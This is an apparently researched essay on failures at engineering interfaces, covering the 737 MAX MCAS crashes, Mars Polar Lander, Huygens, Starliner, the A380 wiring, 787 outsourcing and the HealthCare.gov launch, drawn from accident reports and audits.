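The recordings stopped at about 06:31:55. The pull had reached 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75 for short efforts with both hands.

The captain was often slower to re-trim than Boeing had assumed, but he kept control for more than five minutes. The first officer's corrections were too short, and he lost control in about a minute. KNKT noted that the first officer's training records showed earlier difficulties with aircraft handling. It also criticised the maintenance and the report by the previous flight's captain, so MCAS was far from the only cause. Still, the safety of the design depended on the pilot fully correcting the trim every time MCAS activated, for as long as the sensor was wrong.

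After this crash the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for runaway stabiliser trim, but this did not prevent the second crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that a false reading from the left-hand sensor triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the crew eventually could not overcome the nose-down trim with the column or the switches. Once pilots cut the power to the stabiliser motor, they have to turn a wheel by hand, which gets harder as the aircraft speeds up or goes further out of trim. The joint reviewers noticed that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force on that wheel.

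### The missing alert

The MAX was supposed to display an "AOA DISAGREE" message when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Boeing had installed this message on every new 737 since 2006, and its requirements made the message standard on the MAX too. But the supplier's display software showed the message only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which was optional. Only about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them.

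Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing message did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for a software update in 2020. That judgment had some basis, because the procedure for the message did not require pilots to do anything. But KNKT thought that if the message had appeared, the previous crew would probably have reported it, and the matching maintenance task would have led engineers to check the sensor's actual values.

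This part of the case resembles the Mars Climate Orbiter failure. The requirement was correct, but the delivered software did not meet it, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the aircraft entered service.

### What the reviews concluded

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had spread the analysis over several documents and reused parts of the assessment for the previous 737 without enough checking. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker, although the reviewers saw important differences between the two versions. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but they were in separate groups and received the information in fragments. The reviewers believed the FAA would probably have asked for more analysis if it had had the full details.

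In simulator tests, Boeing made the stabiliser move as if MCAS had activated, but did not simulate the false sensor value that would cause it to activate. The pilots therefore did not have to deal with a shaking control column or conflicting speed and altitude readings. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, found that the accident pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments. It also found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The report made seven recommendations to the FAA.

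*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of a broader, 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the report in harsher language than the technical reviews use, but it agrees with them about the assumptions. It also concludes that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. If so, the MAX is not a clear example of a system that failed even though each part worked as specified.

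### The redesign and the new rules

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with revised software. The flight control computers now compare the two angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by too much, the computers switch off the Speed Trim System, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight and alert the crew. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Boeing limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always control the nose with the column alone. Each change removes one of the old assumptions or makes it matter less.

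In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. For critical design features, the FAA must also validate the assumptions about human behaviour before delegating their safety review to the manufacturer.

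The joint reviewers had also urged the FAA to update its main rule on system safety, as an industry committee had advised in 2001. The FAA did so in 2024. These rules make it harder to leave an assumption unexamined, but somebody still has to recognise it as an assumption.

### Best-effort data and data marked invalid

The Ariane board thought the inertial units should have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude after the error. On the MAX, a sensor did keep sending data, and the aircraft would have been safer if MCAS had ignored it. The two lessons conflict only if a sensor is limited to sending a number or sending nothing.

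A sensor can instead send a validity signal with each value. ARINC 429, a data standard common in airliners, reserves two bits for a status such as "normal operation", "no computed data" or "failure warning". The receiving program can then handle a doubtful value in a way that suits its task. With such a signal, a rocket's computer would never read a diagnostic message as an angle, but it should still use the best available estimate of the rocket's attitude, because the rocket cannot fly without one. MCAS could stop when its sensor data is doubtful. In a limited simulator session, the Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no unsafe behaviour in high-speed turns without MCAS.

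A status signal is only as reliable as the check that produces it. The faulty Lion Air sensor passed its circuit checks, so a status based on them alone would have read "normal". A reliable status also requires comparing the sensor's value with independent evidence, such as the other sensor's reading. The joint reviewers recommended this kind of monitoring and voting for flight-critical functions. A disagreement between two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for a function that can safely switch off, but a function that has to keep running needs a third source.

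## Accident reports: safety knowledge lost between contractors and agencies

The navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter never heard that engineers had cancelled the spacecraft's daily flip. Three other space projects had similar trouble because information that some of the people involved had, or could have found, did not reach others who needed it. As a result, NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander, the European Space Agency (ESA) nearly lost the data from its Huygens probe, and Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on its first flight.

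### Mars Polar Lander and its landing legs

Lockheed Martin built Mars Polar Lander and JPL managed the project, as with the orbiter. The lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after the loss of the orbiter. Contact ended on schedule as it turned to enter the atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had decided that the lander would send no data during the descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) therefore relies on the design, the code and ground tests.

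Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. In tests, the jolt typically triggered a sensor for 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would produce two positive readings.

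The board thought the descent probably ended like this:

1. A leg unfolds and its sensor gives a false signal. The software records a touchdown for that leg.
2. The signal stops, but the software keeps the record.
3. At 40 metres, the software checks for sensors that are stuck on. This one now reads correctly, so it passes.
4. The software starts acting on touchdown records, finds the old one and shuts down the engines.
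5. The lander, already descending at 13 metres per second, falls the rest of the way and hits the ground at about 22 metres per second. The planned speed was 2.4.

Engineers corrected the next lander's software with one line of code that cleared the old record.

The project's system requirements contained a rule that should have prevented this. The software was to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load steady, but it was not to use the readings until the lander was 12 metres (later 40) from the ground. The rule guarded against failed sensors and brief false signals, but its text mentioned neither. When engineers turned the system requirements into software requirements, they kept the early readings but left out the rule against using them and any explanation of why it was needed. The program arguably met its written requirements, which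 makes it more like the Ariane unit than the orbiter's SM_FORCES program.

The reason for the requirement was lost before the requirement itself. If the requirement had mentioned false signals from the legs, someone would have been more likely to notice that it was missing, and testers would have known what to simulate.

The project had several more chances to find the fault. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs of the real lander with the touchdown software running. The sensors gave no signal because a drawing error had led to incorrect wiring. Technicians rewired the sensors and confirmed that they worked by pushing up on the footpads by hand, but they did not unfold the legs again.

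After the loss of the orbiter, JPL also asked more than 50 senior specialists to look for ways the landing could fail. They listed a premature touchdown signal as one possibility, but were satisfied when Lockheed Martin described how the software was supposed to work and how it had been tested.

The board could not establish why the 1997 result did not lead to a change. It suggested that the mechanical engineers might not have passed the result on in time, or that a systems engineer might have heard about it and thought the 40-metre rule already addressed it. That would have been reasonable, since the rule was still in the system requirements.

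Writing the reason next to the rule would have taken almost no effort, and the board recommended that hardware engineers attend reviews of the software that uses their equipment. I expect that repeating the leg test would have been more reliable than either, because it did not depend on anyone recognising that the false signals mattered.

NASA's summary of the lesson, *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), likewise recommends rerunning a test after correcting a fault in it. But the project's staff were short of time. JPL oversaw the project with a team of about ten, many technical areas each depended on one person, and much of the development staff worked 60-hour weeks.

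This is the probable cause of the loss, but nobody has proved it. The board had "little doubt", but it listed seven plausible failures that it could not rule out, including loss of control as fuel shifted between the tanks and a landing on a steep slope. The evidence for the false signal comes from ground tests of an engineering model of the legs, the lander's own legs before launch and, after the loss, the similar 2001 lander. Thomas Young, who led the separate Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, said that the sensors tripped in four out of five tests on the 2001 lander, as Spaceflight Now reported. His team considered a premature shutdown almost certain if the descent got that far, but nobody can check whether it did.

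### Huygens and the speed of its data

Huygens was a European probe designed to parachute through the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan. It was launched in October 1997 aboard NASA's Cassini spacecraft, which carried a European receiver to collect the probe's data and pass them on to Earth.

Cassini would be approaching the probe at up to 5.5 kilometres per second during the descent. Engineers at Alenia Spazio, the Italian company that built the radio link, allowed for the resulting Doppler shift, which raises the frequency of the radio signal. But the motion also makes each bit arrive slightly early. At 5.5 kilometres per second, a stream of 8,000 bits per second speeds up by about 0.15 bits per second. A receiver that kept to the original timing would be off by a whole bit after seven seconds and could no longer separate one measurement from the next.

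The receiver could not adjust its timing by enough. According to MathWorks' *A Model Recovery*, its design came from earlier missions, where it had coped with the Doppler shift at up to 2,000 bits per second. Huygens sent data four times as fast, which made the timing shift four times as large, and nobody adjusted a scaling parameter in the receiver's software to match. As with Ariane 5, engineers reused a working design and overlooked a limit that had not mattered before.

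The Space Review reported that Alenia's engineers had understood early in the design process how the Doppler shift would affect the data, but the finished receiver did not account for it. NASA's reviewers could not easily have caught the omission because they never received the receiver's specifications, which Alenia treated as proprietary. ESA's enquiry board found no direct reference to the Doppler shift in the original mission specifications, and nobody had raised it in any ESA, NASA or independent review. The board, quoted by the journalist Tim Furniss, thought that if anyone on the receiver design team had asked about the effect on the data, "the problem would probably have been discovered in time".

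No one had tested the complete link thoroughly before launch either. ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response* (2005) says that Claudio Sollazzo, the probe's operations manager, asked for a thorough test in flight. Boris Smeds, an ESA radio engineer, proposed having JPL's ground stations send Cassini an imitation of the probe's signal. The mission committee rejected this as unnecessary, and Smeds was told it was too complex. He then found that the stations already had almost all the equipment, and six months later he got permission.

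In the February 2000 test, the receiver worked normally when the signal had no Doppler shift and lost data when the engineers added the shift expected at Titan. The receiver would have passed a simpler test of whether Cassini could pick up the signal.

A task force of 40 people from ESA, NASA and industry considered fixes such as a lower data rate, but none was sufficient, so they changed Cassini's path to pass Titan at 60,000 kilometres instead of the planned 1,200. At that distance, more of Cassini's motion would be at right angles to the line between the two spacecraft, where it causes no Doppler shift, as with the orbiter's thruster firings. ESA (2001) estimated that the change used about a quarter of Cassini's reserve fuel, and it was expected to save nearly all the data.

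If the specification had stated the largest timing shift, the designers could have checked the old receiver against it and the testers could have reproduced it. An end-to-end test before launch could also have found the fault, but only if the test signal included the effects of realistic motion. NASA named both requirements in the title of its lesson, *Test Telecommunications Links End-to-End, and Don't Forget the Doppler (2000)* (2004).

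The new path worked when Huygens descended in January 2005, but the same radio link failed in a different way. One of its two channels needed a special oscillator, which nobody had properly included in the command sequence. *The Huygens Doppler Wind Experiment* records that all the data on that channel were lost, although radio telescopes on Earth picked up the signal and recovered the wind measurements.

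### Starliner and the rocket's clock

Boeing built Starliner under contract to NASA to carry astronauts to the space station. It first flew in December 2019, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket from another company, United Launch Alliance (ULA). After separating from the rocket, the capsule was to fire its thrusters at set times, using a clock it had synchronised with the rocket's.

The rocket sets the correct time during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. According to NASA, a coding error made Starliner read the time from the rocket before the terminal count had begun. After separation, the capsule's computer therefore had the wrong mission time. The thrusters did not perform the burn needed to put the capsule on course for the space station, and it returned to Earth without reaching the station.

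The capsule read the correct clock, but too early. The time is valid only once the terminal count has started, and Boeing's software did not require that condition. ULA's engineers must have known about it, since their rocket set the time. A validity signal like those used on airliners would have let the capsule reject the early value.

Aerospace America reported that Boeing sent boxes loaded with the flight software to ULA in Denver to test how the capsule's electronics worked with the rocket's during launch. But Boeing tested the mission in separate pieces. The capsule picked up the wrong time before launch, and the consequences appeared only after separation, so the launch test would pass, and so would a test of the later phase that started with the clock set correctly. Continuing the joint test as far as the first thruster firing would probably have exposed the problem.

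### The crewed flight of 2024

Starliner carried astronauts for the first time in June 2024. Thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the crew temporarily lost some ability to manoeuvre. NASA brought the capsule back empty. The two astronauts had expected to be away for up to two weeks, but came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, when it published its investigators' report in February 2026. Engineers had still not found the technical root cause.

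The investigators criticised both Boeing and NASA. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that they counted NASA's hands-off oversight among the root causes, because it had left the agency without enough knowledge of the capsule's systems. Inquiries into earlier problems had also stopped before finding direct causes. Scientific American reported that staff raised concerns about access to data during the mission, and that people outside Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program felt particularly excluded. Michigan Public described a loss of trust between NASA and Boeing.

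An agency that lacks detailed knowledge of a spacecraft has a broader problem than a missing line in a specification, because it cannot easily tell which questions to ask its contractor or whether an answer is good enough. JPL's small team had been in much the same position with Mars Polar Lander. The obvious remedies are a contractual right to the data and enough agency engineers to understand them, but both cost money that hands-off oversight is supposed to save.

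The contract model was not solely to blame. SpaceX has flown astronauts to the station under the same NASA programme since 2020. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also said that the agency's wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident reports are very good at explaining how a failure happened. Although JPL's board had no data from the descent, it could trace a signal lasting a few hundredths of a second through the code, show what the engines would do, and identify the sentence missing from the requirements. Surveys and defect counts rarely come close to this level of detail.

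Accident reports are less reliable on why people missed the problem, because investigators, unlike the people involved at the time, know which warning turned out to matter. JPL's board considered 33 ways the lander might have failed, and the specialists who checked the landing beforehand also had many possibilities to weigh. A false touchdown signal was then one concern among many and came with a reassuring explanation, even though it now looks like an obvious thing to pursue.

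Who investigates can also matter. Seven of the 15 members of JPL's board worked at JPL, including the board's chairman, although Young's separate team agreed about the engines. For Starliner, The Space Review noted significant redactions in the 312-page report, some made at Boeing's direction. Outsiders trying to learn what passed between an agency and its contractor may therefore find the contractor's information missing.

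The most serious limitation of accident reports is that investigators mostly look at failures. While examining Mars Polar Lander's software, JPL's board found a second error, which could have stopped the lander from switching to its backup receiver after landing. After the clock error on Starliner, engineers searched the rest of its software and found a fault that would have disrupted the separation of the service module. Boeing confirmed that they corrected it during the flight. Both errors were found because something else had gone wrong. Successful missions presumably carry similar errors that do no harm and go unreported.

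Nobody can say how dangerous a poor interface is without also looking at successful missions. Suppose investigators find badly documented interfaces in nine out of ten lost spacecraft. If nine out of ten successful spacecraft have them too, poor documentation does not explain the losses.

Young's team compared successes with failures. Graham Warwick reported that the team found experienced managers and adequate margins on the successful Mars Global Surveyor and Mars Pathfinder missions, and inexperienced managers and inadequate margins on the two lost Mars missions. Deep Space 1 also had an inexperienced manager and thin margins at first, but it succeeded after senior JPL managers helped, the project reduced its goals and the launch was delayed. This comparison is better evidence than a single accident, but it covers only a handful of missions, and the team knew how each had ended before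 judging its management.

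## Programme audits: the Airbus A380, the Boeing 787 and HealthCare.gov

Most large projects that go wrong finish late, cost far more than planned or barely work at launch, rather than ending in a crash. The Airbus A380 airliner was up to two years late and the Boeing 787 more than three. Only six people chose a plan on the first day of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. In each case, separate companies or sites had built parts that somebody else had to join.

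The evidence is best for HealthCare.gov, because government auditors could read the project's e-mails and contracts and interview its managers. Airbus and Boeing are private businesses, so outsiders know about their delays mainly from company announcements and journalists. The evidence on the 787 also includes a warning that a Boeing engineer wrote before the programme began.

### The A380: wires that were too short

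Airbus divided the work on the A380 among sites in France, Germany, Britain and Spain. Hamburg built and equipped large parts of the fuselage, and Toulouse assembled the aircraft. Each A380 needed about 530 kilometres of cable, with 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors.

Manufacturers prepare most of this wiring as harnesses, which are bundles of pre-cut wires with connectors on the ends. Each wire's length depends on its route past beams, pipes and ducts designed by other people, so the wiring designers needed an up-to-date computer model of everything around the wires. The German and Spanish sites used version 4 of the design program CATIA, while the French and British sites had moved to version 5. Version 5 was largely a new program, and models did not transfer cleanly between the two.

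Suppose an engineer in Toulouse moves a duct, and a harness now has to run 15 centimetres further to get around it. If the change never reaches the model in Hamburg, the designers there will order a harness that is too short. It will match its drawing, and it will pass an electrical test because every wire connects the right pins. Nobody will notice the mistake until a worker in Toulouse tries to plug the harness in. The mismatch in the river example stayed hidden in the same way.

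A complete three-dimensional model of the aircraft should have exposed such mismatches earlier, but Airbus said in October 2006 that it had introduced this model late for the wiring and that people were still learning to use it. The first full comparison therefore took place on the assembly line, with real wires. Airlines also ordered different cabins, so a correction for one customer's aircraft did not always work for the next customer's.

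Workers fitted and reworked the wiring by hand on the first 25 A380s while engineers redesigned it for later ones. Airbus announced three delays between June 2005 and October 2006. Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007, about a year and a half late, and later deliveries slipped by about two years. Airbus's parent company, EADS, expected the delays to reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion between 2006 and 2010.

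Using one version of CATIA would not have been enough to prevent the problem, although people often blame the whole episode on incompatible software. Somebody would still have had to enter each design change and make sure that the people it affected saw it. Airbus seems to have agreed, because it brought in multinational teams and training as well as the same tools for every site. It had become a single company only in 2001, and its national sites still worked in their own ways.

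### The 787: sections that arrived unfinished

Boeing designed most of the structure of its earlier airliners in detail and paid suppliers to make parts from its drawings. For the 787, which it launched in 2004, it gave about 50 main suppliers the requirements for their parts and left much of the detailed design to them. They also had to manage their own subcontractors and install wiring, pipes and ducts before shipping. Mitsubishi made the wings in Japan, Alenia and Vought made fuselage sections in Italy and South Carolina, and Spirit AeroSystems made the nose in Kansas. The suppliers paid much of their own development cost and would earn it back as Boeing delivered aircraft.

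Boeing hoped to join the 787's finished sections near Seattle in as little as three days. The Los Angeles Times column *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*, as quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, compared this to bolting together kits and reported that some of the pieces did not fit.

The first 787 sections arrived in 2007 with much of the suppliers' work undone. They lacked wiring and other systems, and temporary fasteners held some parts together. Boeing's mechanics had to finish the work, often without good records of what the suppliers had done. When they first brought the nose up to the next section, they found a gap of about 8 millimetres.

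Boeing showed the first 787 to the public in July 2007, but it was little more than a shell. The company had planned to fly it within weeks and make the first delivery in May 2008. The 787 first flew in December 2009, and All Nippon Airways received its first aircraft in September 2011, 40 months late. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework* calls the 787 the longest-delayed programme in Boeing's history.

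Outsourcing was only one of the causes. About half of the 787's structure by weight was composite material, and it had a new electrical system and shared computers that ran programs from different suppliers. Fasteners were in short supply, and Boeing's machinists went on strike for two months in 2008. In 2009, tests showed that the join between the wing and the body needed reinforcement. The join is a physical interface, but the problem was structural weakness rather than a mismatch between the two sides.

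### Buying the suppliers back

In July 2009 Boeing bought Vought's 787 factory for $580 million and released Vought from repaying another $422 million. Vought's chief executive said the programme's financial demands had become too great for a company of its size. Boeing also bought out both partners in a neighbouring factory that joined fuselage sections.

Problems with fit continued after Boeing came to own both sides of the joint. In 2020 it found gaps that were too large in the rear fuselage sections of some 787s, which its own South Carolina factory had made and joined. The specification set a precise tolerance of five-thousandths of an inch, or about an eighth of a millimetre, but Boeing had not checked the joints well enough. It suspended deliveries for most of the period from late 2020 to August 2022 while it inspected and repaired aircraft.

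Boeing took much longer to buy back Spirit AeroSystems, the former Wichita division it had sold to an investment firm in 2005. Spirit made the 787's nose and most of the 737's fuselage. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Spirit had built the fuselage. Boeing's workers had opened the panel so that Spirit's staff could repair some rivets, and had left out four bolts when they closed it. They kept no record of opening it, so inspectors didn't know to check it. That July, Boeing agreed to buy Spirit for $4.7 billion in shares, or $8.3 billion including debt. It completed the purchase in December 2025, and Airbus took over the Spirit operations that made Airbus parts.

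### How well Hart-Smith's warning fits

John Hart-Smith, a senior engineer in Boeing's research division, warned about excessive outsourcing in *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001), three years before the 787's launch. He argued that outsourced work needs a more complete and precise specification than in-house work, because colleagues can settle an omission without "costly legal discussions". He also asked how a company would find people able to write such specifications once it no longer made anything itself.

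Hart-Smith wrote that subassemblies often failed to fit because earlier manufacturing steps had used up the whole tolerance, or permitted error. For example, if a joint can absorb 2 millimetres of error and two suppliers are each allowed an error of 1.5 millimetres, both sections can pass inspection and still leave a 3-millimetre mismatch.

One remedy was to keep some work back from the supplier and leave the ends of fuselage sections partly unfastened, so that assembly workers could adjust their shape. Boeing had also redesigned the joints of the 737 when Wichita began to complete whole fuselages. Workers filled the gaps between sections with upper and lower panels instead of joining one full barrel directly to the next. Hart-Smith argued that engineers should redesign a joint whenever different people will assemble it.

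Much of this fits the 787, including his predictions that final assembly would involve rework, that the main manufacturer would absorb its suppliers' overruns, and that it would buy suppliers that could not cope. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reported that the engineers and managers who first heard the paper received it well. Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business when it delivered the first 787s, called the paper "pretty prescient", according to a newspaper interview reproduced in *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013). Daily Kos quotes him as saying, "We went too much with outsourcing."

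Hart-Smith's main argument was about money, and it fits the 787 less well. He expected suppliers to take the profits with almost no risk, as they had on the DC-10, an earlier Douglas airliner. On the 787, Vought struggled to finance its share and Spirit recorded losses. Hart-Smith did mention that suppliers preferred ordinary contracts to sharing the risk, but the 787's suppliers had accepted some of the risk.

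He did recommend outsourcing when a supplier had better machines and could make more precise parts. He also worried that Airbus would create difficult joints in the A3XX, as the A380 was then called, by making part of its wing in Germany. Airbus kept the wing assembly in Britain, and the serious trouble came from the wiring. He was right that dividing an aircraft among sites could cause problems at the boundaries, but he did not foresee which boundary would fail. Nobody knows how many other internal papers predicted disasters that never happened.

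### HealthCare.gov and its data hub

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 so that people in 36 states could compare and buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), managed the project. Three main systems supported the website:

- The identity system created accounts and checked who people were. A company called QSSI built it for several CMS programmes.
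- The marketplace system took applications, decided what people were eligible for and enrolled them in a plan. CGI Federal built it.
- The data hub, also from QSSI, passed questions and answers between the marketplace and outside databases.

*Healthcare.gov* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes the organisations that the hub had to connect. When someone applies for help with insurance premiums, the marketplace sends their details through the hub to the Social Security Administration, which checks their Social Security number and citizenship. If necessary, the Department of Homeland Security checks their immigration status. The Internal Revenue Service supplies their past income and family size, and Equifax, a credit agency, supplies their current income. Four more federal agencies help establish whether the applicant has other coverage.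 When the applicant chooses a plan, the hub forwards the enrolment to the insurer, which sends back a confirmation.

The other 15 marketplaces, run by states or the District of Columbia, could also use the hub. Connecting all 16 marketplaces directly to all eight of these data sources would have needed 128 connections. With a hub, 24 are enough, but a failure of the hub can affect every marketplace that uses it.

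GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) counted 62 CMS contracts and task orders for the website and its supporting systems, worth $840 million by March 2014. The summary of the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Federal Marketplace*, reproduced by beSpacific, gives a slightly different count of 60 contracts with 33 companies.

CMS ordered both the marketplace and the hub in September 2011, but it had specified the hub better. It had a prototype and a clear technical framework for the hub, but did not yet know how many states or people the marketplace would serve. By February 2014, spending commitments had grown from $56 million to $209 million for the marketplace and from $30 million to about $85 million for the hub. Most of the launch faults that the auditors describe were also in the marketplace and identity systems.

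This suggests that a clear specification helped, but the comparison is not a fair test, because the hub was technically simpler. CMS had also chosen an unfamiliar kind of database for both systems. QSSI hired enough specialists for it, while CGI Federal, according to CMS and the database's vendor, did not. The hub's test documents were no better, and only one of the 42 hub test cases that GAO sampled from before the launch specified the expected outputs.

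### The missing systems integrator

The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) found that HealthCare.gov had no effective systems integrator, the organisation responsible for making the parts work as a whole. An adviser recommended hiring an integrator, but CMS's technical managers believed that CMS already filled the role. Staff and contractors later said that few people at CMS had the experience to integrate a project of that size, and that nobody had separated the integrator's duties from the agency's other work.

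When the inspectors asked who led the project, staff named four different divisions, and several named positions that were vacant. CMS had put the policy staff in one division and the technical staff in another, with contracts and budgets elsewhere. In early 2013 it gave overall charge of the project to its chief operating officer, who already had a demanding job, but it never formally announced the appointment.

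Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 documented warnings about HealthCare.gov, but some didn't reach everyone who needed them. Technical staff saw one outside reviewer's reports, while a consulting firm's recommendations went only to senior officials. The official in charge of the technical work said that his staff didn't know about the consultants' findings.

The identity system shows what could go wrong without an integrator. QSSI believed that a planned "anonymous shopper" tool would let visitors look at insurance plans without creating an account, so it expected only some of them to use the identity system. In September 2013 CMS postponed the tool, and everyone who wanted to see plans had to create an account. CMS officials later said that the tool would have required an account anyway. QSSI and CMS thus had different expectations of how many people would use the identity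 system, and nobody had compared them.

That assumption is part of the interface in Parnas's sense. A complete description of the messages between the website and the identity system could still omit it, because each message would look the same whether ten people sent it or a hundred thousand. An integrator who could see the whole site would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

### Changing requirements and too little testing

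GAO emphasized changing requirements more than the lack of a leader. Regulations and policy were unfinished when the programmers started. States had until the end of 2012 to decide whether to run their own marketplaces, and CMS was still settling some benefit and application rules in 2013. CMS also reopened decisions that had seemed final, so CGI Federal had to redo completed work.

The project had a board to approve changes and tell people about them, but the board often cancelled its meetings, and staff sometimes went around it. GAO found about 40 cases in which CMS employees had told contractors, without authority, to spend money on the marketplace, totalling more than $30 million. A team might not hear about a change that affected its part, so the late requirements and the lack of coordination made each other worse.

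The delays left very little time for testing. CMS postponed the marketplace's readiness review from March to September 2013. In August, it still had not completed integration tests with the insurers. Independent reviewers found 45 critical and 324 serious coding errors in September. CMS never ran the complete end-to-end test that its own rules required, because some components arrived too late.

Five days before the launch, limited tests showed that the site could handle far fewer people at once than planned. CMS asked Terremark, which provided the computers, to double the capacity in 72 hours. Terremark rented planes to bring in equipment and finished in time, and an official reported that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

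On 1 October, 250,000 people were using the site at the same time, five times as many as CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours. By the end of the day, six people had submitted an application and selected a plan.

Besides heavy traffic, another reason was that the website moved too much data. For some operations, it asked the marketplace database for information more than 100 times when one or two requests should have been enough. A CMS employee said that the records were also about ten times the ideal size. If both problems affected the same operation, the system was moving 500 to 1,000 times as much data as it needed to. CGI Federal was responsible for both the application and the marketplace database, so better agreements between companies would not have prevented this. Programmers could not see the extent of such faults at first because they had to get through the identity system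 to reach them.

### Two months of repairs

HHS named a new leader for the repair three weeks after the launch, and experienced engineers from technology firms joined the staff and contractors. Together with CMS, they decided to correct the existing code instead of starting again. They made several changes over the following weeks:

- CMS hired QSSI as systems integrator, to coordinate the contractors and help the project's leaders decide what to fix first.
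- The separate command centres gave way to one in Maryland, where technical and policy staff worked side by side. People took on tasks according to their skills, whichever company employed them.
- CMS bought tools for monitoring the whole site. Until then contractors could see only their own systems, and one of the engineers recalled that the team often learned about outages from CNN.
- The board that approved changes began to meet every day.
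- Terremark added capacity, and CMS created online "waiting rooms" for visitors when the site was full.

HealthCare.gov was working 42 per cent of the time in early November and over 90 per cent by the end of the month. It could then handle more than 35,000 people at once. About 1.2 million people had selected a plan by 28 December, and 5.4 million by the end of the first enrolment period in the spring.

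The recovery was quick but incomplete. The repaired site still could not have served the first day's 250,000 visitors at once, and would have sent most of them to a waiting room. The module for paying insurers was still unfinished in February 2014. CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture, whose contract grew from $91 million to more than $175 million in five months.

CMS repaired the system without rebuilding it from scratch, but the repair cannot show how much the integrator contributed because so much else changed at the same time. The contractors had more computers and better monitoring, skilled people had arrived, and the whole department had made the repair a priority. The programmers could also observe the complete system in use, which they had never been able to do before the launch. By all accounts QSSI's appointment improved coordination, but those accounts came from people who had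 just been through an exhausting and successful rescue, which may have influenced their judgement.

### What went wrong at the interfaces

Each programme had more than one kind of weakness where its parts met.

| Programme | Was the interface specified? | Did anyone check it in time? | Who was responsible for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A380 wiring | Yes, but the sites' models did not stay consistent | Not fully until final assembly | Airbus, with national sites that kept their own tools |
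| 787 sections | Yes, but the suppliers did much of the detailed design | Boeing knew too little about unfinished work | Boeing, which had passed much of the work to suppliers |
| HealthCare.gov | Fairly well for the hub, poorly for the marketplace, and not at all for the identity system's traffic | There was no complete end-to-end test | Nobody clearly, until CMS hired QSSI |

The A380 comes closest to a case where interfaces were specified but not checked. HealthCare.gov is the clearest example of a missing owner. Boeing was always formally responsible for the 787, but it had outsourced much of the work through which it would normally have learned about problems.

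Late requirements explain much of the HealthCare.gov failure and some of the A380's, where airlines' cabin choices kept changing the wiring. They explain less of the 787's problems. New technology mattered in all three projects, and it would have caused delays even if one company had built everything in one place. For example, a single builder would still have had to strengthen the 787's wing joint.

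Schedule pressure may be the strongest rival explanation, but it is not really separate from the interface problems. Boeing's suppliers shipped unfinished sections, and CMS launched an untested website, to meet deadlines. CMS staff and contractors never seriously discussed a delay, and some wrongly thought the law required the site to open on 1 October. With six more months they would probably have found many of the faults, but they would have done so by joining the parts and testing them together. The shortage of time did most of its damage at that stage, when corrections generally cost more than earlier ones.

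### Audits and the missing successes

Auditors can follow a project over several years. The HealthCare.gov inspectors interviewed 86 people and had 2.5 million documents to search, so they could show who received a warning and what they did next. Accident reports usually give a better account of the physical or technical sequence of events. The HealthCare.gov audits, for example, list capacity problems, coding errors and missing functions, but don't show how much of the downtime each one caused.

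Auditors also tend to compare a project with recommended practice, which can make every departure look like a cause. GAO criticised CMS for not writing an acquisition strategy, which sets out the risks of a purchase and how to manage them. But CMS officials said they didn't write one for any of their major computer systems. The missing document may have made things worse, but it does not explain why HealthCare.gov did so much worse than the agency's other projects. Similarly, CMS had coordinated the contractors itself for Medicare's prescription drug programme in 2006. That launch also had problems, but CMS corrected them quickly, so a simpler project could manage without a separate integrator.

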